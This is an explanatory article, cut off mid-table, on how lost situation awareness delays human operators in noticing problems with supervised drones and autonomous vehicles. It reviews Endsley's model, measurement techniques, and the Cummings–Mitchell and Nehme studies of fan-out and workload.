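# Loss of situation awareness as a cause of delay in human supervision of autonomous vehicles

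## What an operator has to notice, understand and foresee

Situation awareness is a person's current grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The idea began with pilots and flight instructors, who talked about having "the big picture". Psychologists have since applied it to air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, football players and the people who supervise vehicles that drive or fly themselves.

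A supervisor who loses situation awareness can leave a vehicle in trouble without help for seconds or minutes because they do not know that anything is wrong. Recognition delay is the time between a vehicle needing attention and its operator realising it. This delay is only part of the vehicle's wait, since the operator may also be busy with another vehicle and then needs time to solve the problem. However, nobody in the control room can see recognition delay while it is happening.

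### Supervisory control

Most operators of autonomous vehicles exercise supervisory control, which means that they set goals for an automated system, watch it and step in now and then, while the system does the moment-to-moment control. An operator of survey drones, for instance, draws a route on a map and presses a button. The drones' computers then hold height, correct for wind and follow the route, and the operator may do nothing but watch for an hour.

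A driver with both hands on the wheel feels a flat tyre almost at once, but a supervisor knows about a vehicle only from a screen. That knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they look away, and with several vehicles they are always looking away from most of them. If an operator watches six drones in turn for ten seconds each, every drone goes unwatched for fifty seconds of each minute. When a fault starts at a random moment, the operator takes about 21 seconds on average to look at the right part of the screen. That figure is close to the minimum for this way of working, because it assumes perfect diligence and instant understanding.

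### Endsley's three levels

The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988 and built a model around it in 1995. She divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception (level 1) means noticing the things that matter "within a volume of time and space". Comprehension (level 2) means understanding what they mean for the person's goals, and projection (level 3) means predicting what they will do in the near future.

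Researchers cite this definition most, according to Uhlarik and Comerford's *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (2002), but the review also found that many researchers reject it. Nine articles in a single special issue of *Human Factors* gave nine different definitions. Gilson, Garland and Koonce had already remarked in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, the proceedings of a 1993 conference in Orlando, that the term seemed to mean something different to almost everyone. Participants at the conference did agree that awareness can be fragile and takes time to rebuild, which matters most for delay.

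*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) restricts situation awareness, in Endsley's sense, to information that is critical to the task in hand. Endsley also excludes whatever does not change, so an air traffic controller's situation awareness includes where the aircraft are now but not how many airports lie in the sector.

In her model, limits on attention and working memory restrict awareness. A person can attend to only a few things at a time, so most of a crowded screen goes unread at any moment. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, has little room and loses its contents within seconds unless the person rehearses them. An operator who sees an odd reading on one drone and turns to another may have forgotten the reading half a minute later.

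Experience helps operators overcome much of this difficulty. A mental model is a person's stored knowledge of how something works, such as how a drone behaves when its satellite signal weakens. An operator with a good mental model can match the pattern on the screen to one they already know instead of reasoning from the readings to the fault. The forecast, and sometimes even the right action, comes to mind along with the diagnosis. Goals and expectations also direct attention, so someone who knows that a drone's route passes close to restricted airspace will check that drone more often. Conspicuous signals, by contrast, pull attention away from the current goal and towards a new one.

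The same shortcuts can slow an operator down when the situation is not what they expect. Green and colleagues point out that experts sometimes miss or misread information that contradicts their expectations, such as an aircraft type that does not match the controller's written record of the flight.

Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the activity of acquiring that knowledge. This is awkward for the study of delay, because a delay is a matter of how long the activity takes. Adams, Tenney and Pew, whose rival account Uhlarik and Comerford present alongside hers, include both the state and the activity. They describe a continuing cycle in which what a person knows directs where they look, and what they find changes what they know. Their account is in some ways better suited to studying delay, but it offers no way to measure either the state or the cycle. That is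 probably part of the reason Endsley's model has become the usual one.

### A drifting drone, minute by minute

In a hypothetical example of the levels, an operator is supervising six survey drones, one of which is flying along the edge of an area closed to aircraft.

At 10:00:00 the drone's navigation sensor begins to drift. The drone corrects its course using the wrong position and bends slowly towards the closed area. At 10:00:40 the position-error figure on the operator's screen starts to climb from its usual 3 metres. No operator could have known about the drift before then. Perception comes at 10:01:30, when she sees the figure at 30 metres. By 10:01:50 she has understood that the sensor is failing and that the drone is not where the map shows it. She does not yet know that she has to intervene, because over open fields such a drift would be only a nuisance. At 10:02:05 she works out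 that on its present path the drone will cross the boundary at about 10:05:00. Recognition has taken two minutes and five seconds from the start of the drift. She needs another 25 seconds to choose and send a command to hover, and the drone stops with two and a half minutes to spare.

Suppose instead that she is studying another drone's camera picture and does not look at the figure until 10:04:10. She understands and projects as quickly as before, so she realises at 10:04:45 that the drone needs help. Her command goes out at 10:05:10, ten seconds after the drone has crossed the line. All the extra delay came before she looked, and a loud alarm might have removed it.

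An alarm would do much less for an operator who sees the figure on time but misunderstands it. Suppose she looks at 10:01:30, remembers that the satellite signal dropped out twice that morning behind a hill, and assumes it has happened again. She changes her mind only at 10:03:40, when the figure is still climbing, and at 10:03:55 she sees where the drone is heading. She is nearly two minutes late, although a camera tracking her eyes would have recorded a prompt look at the right number.

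Projection can fail even when the operator has noticed and understood the problem. At 10:01:50 she knows that the sensor is drifting, but she estimates from the drift's slow first minute that the drone has ten minutes before it reaches anything that matters, so she finishes a report first. At 10:04:20 she looks again and finds the drone forty seconds from the boundary. If asked at 10:03 whether the drone had a fault, she would have said yes, but she did not know that it needed immediate attention.

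The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a well-known parallel to the middle case, in which the operator looks promptly but misunderstands what they see. A relief valve stuck open, but the control panel appeared to show it closed because the indicator registered only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators saw that the pipe beyond the valve was much hotter than normal but attributed this to leftover heat. Damage to the reactor did not begin until about two hours after the accident started, so there was time to act if the operators had understood the problem.

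Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist who wrote the opening essay in Gilson and colleagues' proceedings, thought that operators rarely lack awareness entirely, and that a wrong picture of the situation causes far more trouble than having none. If he is right, "loss" is a slightly misleading word, and the long delays are easier to understand, because an operator with a coherent but false picture has no particular reason to start searching, as one who feels lost would.

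### Errors at each level

Endsley later turned the levels into a taxonomy of errors. The table below follows the version reproduced in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) and adds the drone as an illustration.

| Level | Error | What it could look like with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data not available | The screen does not show the position error at all |
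| Perception | Data hard to detect or tell apart | The figure appears in small grey type among forty others |
| Perception | Failure to monitor or observe data | The operator does not look at the panel |
| Perception | Misperception | She reads 30 metres as 3.0 |
| Perception | Memory loss | She sees the figure, turns to another drone and forgets it |
| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | Nobody has taught her what the figure stands for |
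| Comprehension | Wrong mental model | She applies what she knows of another drone, whose figure climbs harmlessly in turns |
| Comprehension | Over-reliance on default values | She assumes that the sensor is sound because it nearly always is |
| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | She cannot tell how fast a drift of this kind bends the path |
| Projection | Over-projection of current trends | She assumes that a slow drift will stay slow |

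"Perception" here covers both display faults and operator lapses, though a designer would treat a missing number very differently from one the operator ignored.

The best-known count made with the taxonomy is in Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), which classified 76% of pilots' situation awareness errors as failures of perception. The sample came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database to which flight crews and others send reports voluntarily, so it includes only errors that somebody noticed afterwards and chose to report. The 76% is therefore a share of reported errors, although people often repeat it as though it described flying in general. It doesn't measure how often pilots lose awareness per hour of flight or how long the errors lasted.

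Researchers still rely on reports of this kind. A November 2024 study of helicopter air ambulances by the US Federal Aviation Administration's medical institute found that situation awareness was the most frequently cited human factor in 155 reports. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware*, 102 of those reports came from the voluntary reporting system.

Perception errors were less dominant in anaesthesia than among pilots. Schulz and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 200 consecutive eligible reports from a German anaesthesia incident reporting system, also voluntary and anonymous, and found a situation awareness error in 163 of them. Perception errors accounted for 38% of the 200 reports, comprehension errors for 31.5% and projection errors for 12%. For a fair comparison with the pilots, perception errors made up about 47% of the situation awareness errors.

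Even that number depends on how the errors were counted. When related errors occurred at several levels, the two experts recorded only the most basic one, so if a doctor never saw a reading and therefore never understood the patient's state, they recorded one error, under perception. This rule is sensible, but it increases the share of errors recorded at the lowest level. The experts also found the levels hard to tell apart. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether there had been an error of awareness at all, but in only 67% on which level it belonged to (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The taxonomy is useful for thinking about how help comes late, but the percentages deserve more caution than they usually get.

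### Too much work and too little

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. When workload is high, an operator has little attention or memory to spare for a vehicle that has had no problems so far, so a lasting change in one of its readings can go unnoticed.

The opposite condition has several names, which writers sometimes conflate. Boredom is the restless, inattentive state caused by a task with too little activity or variety. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, and it can occur without boredom. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. It concerns trust more than tiredness. Seldom checking a system that almost never fails is not necessarily complacency, because it may be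 a good use of the operator's time.

Together, these ideas imply a testable claim that both too much work and too little can delay recognition. In the drone example, an overloaded operator does not look at the figure because she is looking at something else, while an underloaded operator does not look because she has stopped expecting it to change. Either might look at 10:04:10 instead of 10:01:30, so the delay alone cannot show which cause was responsible. To distinguish them, a study has to time the recognition and also vary, or at least record, the amount of work.

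### Measuring awareness

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, so they have measured it in several indirect ways. The most thoroughly studied is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions, such as where each aircraft is, which one is climbing and which will leave the sector next. The score is the share of correct answers.

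Critics worried that memories would fade before the operator could answer, and that the freezes would disturb the task. Endsley tested both concerns and found that accuracy did not fall as the time since the freeze increased, and that neither the number nor the length of the freezes affected performance. Uhlarik and Comerford collect other objections that are harder to answer. A question can itself remind the operator of something, so a correct answer does not show that they would have thought of it unprompted. It also does not show what they would have done next.

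The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when they have a moment, and the score is the time they take to answer correctly. However, the questions add to the operator's work. Operators can also rate their own awareness afterwards, most often with the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which asks how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. These ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task, but operators don't know what they have missed.

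Green and colleagues report that in recent meta-analyses SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well. SART predicted it only weakly, and did not predict scores on the objective questions. They also report the criticism that SART largely measures workload. This is a particular problem here because SART includes attentional demand in its score, so a study that used it to show that heavy workload reduces awareness would find some connection even if workload had no effect.

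None of these scores measures how long an operator takes to notice a problem. Suppose the experimenter freezes the drone simulation at 10:03:00 and asks which vehicle has a navigation fault. One operator would have noticed it five seconds later and another not for four minutes, yet both give the same wrong answer and get the same mark. SPAM records how long an operator takes to answer a question, but the question itself directs the operator to the subject, and no one asks such questions in the control room.

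Freezes could in principle yield a delay, given enough of them. If an experimenter stopped the simulation at many different intervals after the same fault, with fresh participants each time, the results would trace a curve $S(t)$, the share of operators who still do not know about the fault $t$ seconds after it began. Provided that nobody who has noticed the fault forgets it again, the average recognition delay is the area under that curve:

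$$\bar{D} = \int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt$$

Studies usually freeze the task at random times, ask questions about the whole situation and average the results, which does not produce that curve. This method can show that awareness was lower in one condition than in another, which makes a longer delay plausible, but it does not show whether the delay would be two seconds or two minutes.

The time an operator takes to respond to a fault does not directly measure awareness. Good awareness raises the chance of a good response but does not guarantee one, as Green and colleagues stress, so a late command may come from an operator who understood the problem but hesitated. Critics of the concept object that it is circular to infer lost awareness from a late response and then use it to explain the lateness. To measure recognition delay properly, a researcher needs to know when the vehicle began to need attention,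 which a simulator can log, and needs a separate sign of when the operator realised this. A glance can come before the operator understands the problem, and a command comes too late because it includes the time spent deciding. The closest measure is a button that operators press as soon as they notice something wrong, though asking them to press it also reminds them to look.

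## Four simulated aircraft and one operator

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied how many aircraft one person can supervise. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones while software logged their mouse clicks. The researchers then worked out how long the drones had waited for help, and why. They tried to time recognition delay this way so that operators would not have to press a button when they noticed something. They concluded that one person can supervise far fewer aircraft than the usual formula implies, mainly because operators are slow to realise that an aircraft needs them.

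### Fan-out

The usual formula estimates the fan-out, the upper limit on the number of vehicles one operator can supervise. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood proposed it for ground robots. It needs only two measurements, neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). NT is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before the vehicle's performance falls below an acceptable level. IT is how long the operator then spends understanding the problem, solving it and sending the solution.

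Each vehicle goes through a repeating cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the operator for only IT of it. Dividing the length of the cycle by the time each vehicle takes up gives the number of vehicles that fit:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

A hypothetical drone can fly alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it flies alone, the operator has time to help ten others for 30 seconds each, so the fan-out is 300/30 + 1 = 11.

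No real operator could manage 11 vehicles. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists the formula's assumptions: vehicles need help one at a time and get it immediately, and the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention and always turns to the vehicle that needs it. A vehicle has to wait whenever one of these conditions is not met.

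### Three kinds of waiting

Suppose two drones develop faults within seconds of each other. The operator can deal with only one at a time, so the second has a queue delay until she is free. If she finishes with the first and does not realise the second is in trouble, its recognition delay begins. Once she turns to the second drone, it still waits during its interaction time while she works out what to do.

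Cummings and Mitchell call recognition delay "wait time due to loss of situation awareness," and they expected it to grow under both heavy and light workloads.

Recognition delay is measured from the moment the vehicle's performance drops below the acceptable level. That moment is obvious after an engine failure, but when a navigation sensor drifts slowly, somebody has to decide how much drift is acceptable. In the earlier example of the drone near the closed area, the operator recognised the problem 125 seconds after the drift began. If the acceptable error were 30 metres, the delay would be measured from when the error reached 30 metres, and it would be about 35 seconds.

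Interaction time includes a delay, because an operator who turns from one drone to another has to recall where the new one is going, what it is carrying and what has changed since she last looked. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, and they suspect that it takes less time for operators who have kept better track of events. Nehme and Cummings add that the delay from switching may differ when the vehicles are of different types or have different tasks. The experiment could not measure reorientation, because the software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when she understood its situation. This also makes the end of recognition delay uncertain. Some operators will select a drone to find out whether anything is wrong with it, and the seconds before they find out are then counted as interaction time.

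Cummings and Mitchell add up the queue delays (WTQ) and the recognition delays (WTSA) and put the total into the formula:

$$WT = \sum_{i=1}^{X} WTQ_i + \sum_{j=1}^{Y} WTSA_j \qquad\qquad FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

Here X is the number of queues that form and Y is the number of times the operator fails to realise that a vehicle needs help. In the invented example, suppose that each time a drone needs help, it waits 10 seconds in a queue and 60 seconds for the operator to recognise the need. The fan-out falls from 11 to 300/100 + 1 = 4. Removing only the recognition delay raises it to 300/40 + 1 = 8.5, while removing only the queue delay raises it to about 4.3. With both delays in place, a control panel that halved the interaction time would raise it to about 4.5.

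Cummings and Mitchell justify the new formula by saying that waiting in effect lengthens the interaction. The arithmetic behind the first formula gives the same result if the operator helps no other vehicle during the wait. Each drone then has a cycle of 400 seconds and takes 100 seconds of the operator's time, so the operator can handle four. This assumption is fair for recognition delay when the operator is idle, but wrong for queue delay, because the operator is then busy with another drone and the formula has already counted those seconds as that drone's interaction time. In this example the error is small (the answer should be about 4.4 instead of 4), but it would grow with longer queues.

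### The experiment

Each participant had a map on one screen and the mission schedule on another. The drones flew themselves along preset routes to attack 19 enemy air defence targets. At each target the operator had a ten-second window to arm the weapon, then a twenty-second window to fire it. A drone that reached a live target circled there until it received an order, so it would circle indefinitely if the operator forgot about it.

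Unexpected events then disrupted the schedule. New targets and threats appeared, commanders cancelled some targets, and a drone could fail and have to fly home. Each operator took part in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 of these replanning events and one with 13, some of which came two or three to a minute. The simulation ran at about four times real speed so that a whole strike would fit into half an hour. The operators also had to answer questions from a simulated commander in a chat window.

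Three participants worked with each of four levels of decision support. The manual group had a table of times. The passive group had the same information as a coloured timeline of the next 15 minutes. For the active group, the computer also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at the same time, and it recommended postponing particular targets. The super-active group had management by exception, in which a computer announces each action and carries it out unless a person objects. The computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action.

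Ten men and two women took part, with an average age of 26. Nine were military officers or officer trainees, and nine had flown aircraft, for about 120 hours on average. None had operational experience with drones. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to pass a practice session before the experimental sessions.

### How long the drones waited

The table combines the journal article's averages with the ranges in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the technical report on the same experiment. The interaction shares are the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

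| Kind of waiting | Mean | Range | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition delay | 263.7 s | 10–831 s | 63% | 72% |
| Queue delay | 35.0 s | 0–182 s | 5% | 11% |
| Interaction time | 81.5 s | 19–299 s | 32% | 17% |

These figures are almost certainly totals for a whole session, although the article reads as though they were averages for a single event. Mitchell and colleagues list them beside other session scores, such as workload ratings, and compare them between sessions as totals. The arithmetic also fits, since twelve people in two sessions each make 24 sessions, and 24 times each mean is a whole number of seconds (6,329 for recognition delay).

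An average session therefore contained nearly four and a half minutes (263.7 seconds) of recognition delay. The researchers did not publish the typical length of one delay, but they say that recognition delays were rarer than queues and interactions, and that each lasted many times longer than an interaction. Mitchell and colleagues describe one operator who left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following its plan. That single lapse is longer than the average total for a session, so a few very long delays probably account for much of that total. The standard deviation, 239.7 seconds, is almost as large as the mean, which fits that explanation.

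At least one drone was waiting during 346 seconds of the average session, about a fifth of it. This is less than the sum of the three means because drones sometimes waited at the same time for different reasons.

Cummings and Mitchell put the wait times from the busier session into their new formula. Predicted capacity fell by 36% with management by exception and by as much as 67% with other kinds of support. For an operator who could control 11 drones under the old formula, a 36% drop would leave seven and a 67% drop fewer than four. These percentages include queue delay, although the article's abstract attributes the 36% to loss of situation awareness.

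These predictions also cover fleet sizes that the experiment did not test. Every participant supervised four drones, and the waits would presumably be longer with eight and shorter with two. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a forecast. Nehme and Cummings object that neither version of fan-out measures whether the mission as a whole goes well. A fixed limit also cannot show when a particular operator is about to fall behind. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) later adapted the work into a model that predicts supervision failures in real time.

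### Fixation on the schedule

In the busier session, the active group had the longest recognition delays. The researchers had expected the passive and active groups to have the shortest, because their members would be neither overwhelmed nor idle. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, attribute the long delays mainly to a button that let operators request more time at a target.

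Anyone in the experiment could use the button, and the simulation granted each request with a probability that depended on how early it came:

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/450}$$

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made five minutes ahead had a 49% chance, and one made a minute ahead had about 12%. The operators did not know the formula, only that early requests did better. Each reply took five seconds, and they could not make another request until it came.

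The active display gave its users constant reasons to ask for postponements. The computer dimmed the timeline except where it predicted that several drones would need attention at once, and it showed a recommended postponement beside the drone concerned. Following the advice removed that conflict but sometimes created another one later, which the computer then highlighted. Its predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for ten or fifteen minutes ahead, but they looked the same on the screen, and operators under pressure treated them as equally likely.

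Operators in the active group ended up trying to perfect the whole schedule instead of dealing with the next few minutes. In the busier session they made an average of 27 requests each, compared with 5 in the manual group and 12 and 16 in the other two groups. Waiting for 27 replies takes at least two and a quarter minutes, not counting the time spent deciding what to ask for.

Many operators also kept asking until the last possible moment. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate very small probabilities, but another possible explanation, given the formula, is that repeated requests would often have worked. If each request was an independent draw, an operator who asked every five seconds throughout the last minute had a 58% chance of eventually getting the postponement for that drone, while the other three went unwatched.

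Operators with timelines also stopped looking at the map. Mitchell and colleagues saw members of the active and passive groups fly drones straight through threat areas that were visible on it. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed a firing window, then discovered that the drone was circling at a different target. The manual group did better at this because its table gave clock times and the clock happened to be on the map screen. Its members had to keep turning to that screen to check the time, so they saw where the drones were.

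These observations plausibly explain how attention to a future problem can delay recognition of a present one. But they come from only three people with each display, and the active group had the highlighting and the recommendations together. The experiment therefore cannot show which of the two caused the harm, or whether either would have caused any without the button.

### Delay under management by exception

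Under management by exception, the automation handled the routine work of arming and firing, so an operator could no longer leave a drone circling at a live target by forgetting to fire. The operator still had to notice when a drone was going to fly into a new threat area or arrive too late for its target, and change its route. This group had the shortest recognition delays of the four, but some delay remained because the remaining problems were unexpected and a person had to find them.

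Automatic firing also made some delays more serious. Commanders announced cancelled targets in the chat window, with a sound. A manual operator who missed the message might still fail to fire for some other reason. Under management by exception, the weapon fired unless somebody intervened, so an operator who noticed the cancellation a few seconds too late could not stop it.

Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier session. The manual and management-by-exception groups did this more often than the other two, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.878). Both papers interpret the errors in the management-by-exception group as a sign of complacency. That is possible, but the researchers did not record how often these operators checked what the computer was doing, or compare this with how much checking its reliability warranted.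 When members of the group correctly stopped an attack, they used the veto box in only 5 of 13 cases. In the rest they generally took the longer route of removing the target from the plan, which Mitchell and colleagues take as evidence that they understood the situation well.

### How far to trust the figures

With three people per group, one inattentive participant could greatly change a group's average. The level of automation had no significant overall effect on recognition delay (p = 0.144), but an experiment this small could easily miss a large effect. In the busier session, the active group had significantly longer delays than the management-by-exception group (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence, because the researchers made that comparison after the overall test found no significant effect, prompted by an odd-looking graph.

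The effect of the number of events is more convincing, because it was measured by comparing the same participants across both sessions. Total recognition delay was significantly higher in the session with 13 events (p = 0.001). But that session had six more events, so the total could have risen even if operators took no longer to notice each problem. Recognition delay's share of all waiting rose from 63% to 72%, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.116).

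A larger difficulty is that the researchers' two accounts differ on what counted as recognition delay. In the journal article, they say they scored it when a drone needed help and the operator was inactive, meaning neither attending to the problem nor engaged in any other task. Under that rule, the figure leaves out time when the operator is so absorbed in one drone that she doesn't know another is in trouble. It would also leave out much of the fixation on the schedule, unless the scorers treated studying a timeline as inactivity.

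In the technical report, Mitchell and colleagues scored a wait as interaction if the drone had the operator's attention, as queueing if the operator was busy with another drone and came promptly afterwards, and as recognition delay otherwise. Recognition delay would therefore include waits caused by operators too absorbed to notice a problem, but also waits caused by operators who knew about a problem and chose to leave it, as some apparently did. One overwhelmed participant gave up on a drone's remaining targets and left it circling for more than seven minutes while he looked after others. Mitchell and colleagues praise this as a sensible way to shed work, but they may also have scored those seven minutes as recognition delay, which would treat a decision as a failure to notice.

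Both publications report the same averages, so at most one of their descriptions can be exactly right. The figure of 263.7 seconds is too low if the first rule was used and probably too high if the second was. Recognition delay was more than seven times queue delay, so it would take a good deal of misclassification to reverse their order. But the exact shares of 63% and 72% depend on a rule that readers can't reconstruct from the publications.

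Some of the waiting time was also a fixed penalty instead of a measured delay. Mitchell and colleagues added 30 seconds whenever an operator missed a target, and 45 seconds whenever a drone failed to make a required damage check after an attack. The 30 seconds was at least as long as the arming and firing windows combined. The 45 seconds was the time the check would have taken, which is not necessarily related to how long the operator was unaware that the check was due.

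These penalties make it harder to interpret what looks like the technical report's strongest result, a correlation of −0.894 between recognition delay and the overall performance score. A missed target lowered the score and could also lengthen the delay because of how delay was defined, so the two would have been correlated even if the operator's awareness had played no part.

The researchers tried to measure awareness independently by asking twelve questions in each session about the present situation and what would happen next, but the answers disagreed with ratings by expert observers. Mitchell and colleagues dropped the answers and kept the ratings. The observers' scale gave fewer points when lost awareness caused long waits at targets or missed targets, which partly explains why the ratings agree with recognition delay. The technical report attributes its statistical results to the observers'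 ratings, but in *Operator Scheduling Strategies*, Cummings and Mitchell attribute the same results to the questions. With either measure, the experiment provides no separate indication of when an operator realised that a drone needed help.

Inexperience may also have lengthened the delays. Mitchell and colleagues say that their participants were not experts and that substantial training could change the results, particularly for recognition delay. They expected recognition delay to remain the largest part of the waiting time even if it improved considerably, but they did not test trained operators.

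The experiment provides almost no evidence about boredom. The researchers had predicted that people with management by exception would notice unexpected problems late because they had too little to do, but those people had the shortest delays. Mitchell and colleagues explain that everybody was busy, so any relief was welcome. A 30-minute session with 19 targets and at least seven changes of plan is very different from the watches of several hours in which researchers have since studied boredom.

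The technical report's boldest conclusion is that there will always be a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles become. Boredom matters to this conclusion because the formula alone does not imply such a limit. If the invented drone could fly alone for 3,000 seconds instead of 300, with the same waits, the fan-out would rise from 4 to 31. It would stay at 4 only if recognition delay grew from one minute to sixteen as problems became rarer.

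## A model of how busyness lengthens delay

The revised fan-out formula uses a single average for recognition delay, although Cummings and Mitchell expected the delay to vary with workload. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built a computer simulation in which a vehicle waits longer for attention if its operator has recently been very busy or very idle. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, added a relation between busyness and delay that they had measured in an experiment. Their data support the longer delays for busy operators, but the longer delays for idle operators depend largely on an analogy with a psychological law from 1908.

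### Events, a queue and a penalty

Nehme's program is a discrete-event simulation: it jumps from one event to the next without calculating every second in between. An event is anything that needs the operator. For example, a drone may reach a target, where somebody has to search its camera picture, or a new threat area may appear across its route. Operators also create events when they decide to improve a plan. The simulated operator deals with one event at a time, and the others queue.

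Most vehicle events depend on an earlier one. A drone cannot need help at its second target until the operator has finished with the first and the drone has flown on. After each search, the program therefore draws a random flight time z, based on the flights in real sessions. If the operator noticed everything at once, the drone would join her queue z seconds later. Nehme adds a penalty for lost situation awareness:

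$$z' = z + y(\rho)$$

The penalty y(ρ) is the recognition delay, and ρ is the operator's utilization, the share of time she has been busy with tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{time spent on tasks}}{\text{total time}}$$

An operator who has spent 120 of the last 150 seconds on searches and route changes has a utilization of 80%. When measuring utilization in an experiment, Nehme does not count watching as a task, so someone who studied the map for ten minutes without touching anything would have a utilization of zero.

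Nehme assumed that the penalty follows a U-shaped curve, a parabola that can have a flat bottom. The four numbers that define the curve are the smallest penalty, the utilization at the centre, the width of the flat part and the height of the ends.

### One pass through the simulation

Take an invented curve with a penalty of 5 seconds anywhere between 30% and 70% utilization, rising to 50 seconds at 0% and 100%. Outside the flat part, its equation is

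$$y(\rho) = 5 + 45\left(\frac{|\rho - 0.5| - 0.2}{0.3}\right)^2$$

which gives 10 seconds at 80% and 25 seconds at 90%.

Three hundred seconds into a mission, the operator finishes a search for drone A. Her utilization over the last 150 seconds is 80%, so the penalty is 10 seconds. The program draws a flight time of 60 seconds. Drone A will reach its next target at 360 seconds but will not join the queue until 370.

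Meanwhile the operator works on drone C until 340 seconds, has nothing to do for 15 seconds, and starts a 25-second search for drone B at 355. Drone A joins the queue at 370 and waits until she finishes with B at 380. She then starts a 25-second search for drone A, which ends at 405. Drone A has waited 45 seconds in all, 10 of them unnoticed, 10 in the queue and 25 while she worked on it.

At 405 seconds the program calculates her utilization again. She has been busy for 135 of the last 150 seconds, or 90%, so the next penalty is 25 seconds. Drone A's new flight time is 70 seconds, so it reaches its third target at 475 seconds and joins the queue at 500. No other vehicle needs her attention by then, so she is idle while the drone waits the full 25 seconds.

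The first penalty did not lengthen the wait, because she would have been busy with drone B until 380 seconds anyway. It only turned ten seconds of queue delay into recognition delay. The second lengthened the wait by 25 seconds because she was free to help but did not know she was needed. For an operator who is rarely free, much of the penalty overlaps with queueing, as the first one did here.

The program continues like this to the end of the mission, then runs thousands more missions with new random draws and averages the results. Each penalty also affects later ones, because a long penalty postpones work and so lowers the operator's utilization. Lower utilization shortens the next penalty if the operator was busy, but lengthens it if the operator was already idle, because an idler operator notices even later.

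### Why a busy operator notices late

The simulation takes its penalty from a curve and does not represent where the operator looks, so the explanation for the curve has to come from research on attention. *Applied Attention Theory* describes executive control as limiting a person to one activity at a time, or a few compatible ones. An operator panning a camera to find a car, for example, cannot also read the map.

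High utilization therefore leaves less time for looking at the other vehicles. Suppose the operator takes 10 seconds to check the whole fleet and does so only between tasks. A full round then takes 10/(1 − ρ) seconds on average, which is 20 seconds at 50% utilization, 50 seconds at 80% and 100 seconds at 90%. If a fault starts at a random moment, she looks at it about half a round later, so raising utilization from 80% to 90% doubles the delay from 25 to 50 seconds. This happens even if she stays calm and spends all her spare time checking.

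Under pressure, an operator may concentrate on one task or one part of a display and stop checking the rest. This tendency, called attentional narrowing, lengthens the delay further because she spends even her spare moments on that task. The operators in the four-drone experiment who kept trying to perfect their schedule are probably an example.

Heavy load can also delay recognition even when the operator has seen every vehicle. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, studied people who sent simulated vehicles into a maze to collect objects and lost any vehicle still inside when time ran out. A visual alert appeared when a vehicle needed help or the mission was about to end. Scores were highest with four to six vehicles. People who had eight tended to send too many into the maze near the end, realised this in the last minute and rushed to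 reroute them, often too late. In Endsley's terms this looks like a failure of projection, since they had misjudged how much they could finish in the time left.

### The threat-area experiment

Nehme measured the curve in an online experiment in which 74 people each supervised five simulated vehicles. The participants were aged 18 to 50, and ten had experience with unmanned vehicles. They practiced for about ten minutes, then spent ten minutes directing vehicles to targets and searching camera images for objects such as cars and swimming pools. Some had five identical drones, others had three drones and two slower underwater vehicles, and the rest had a mixture of three vehicle types. The identical drones kept people busiest. Average utilization was about 64% with two vehicle types and 54% with three.

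Nehme measured recognition delay from the moment a new threat area crossed a vehicle's route to the moment the participant responded. He chose threat areas because avoiding them was the participants' highest priority, whereas they might start a camera search late on purpose. He divided each session into four 2.5-minute windows, calculated each person's utilization and average delay in each window, and grouped the results by utilization into bands of ten percentage points.

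| Team | Delay when busy | Delay when less busy | Overall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five identical drones | Longer at 70–90% than at 60–70% | Too few data | p = 0.0598 |
| Two vehicle types | Longer at 80–90% than at 40–70% | Longer at 30–40% than at 40–70% | p = 0.0392 |
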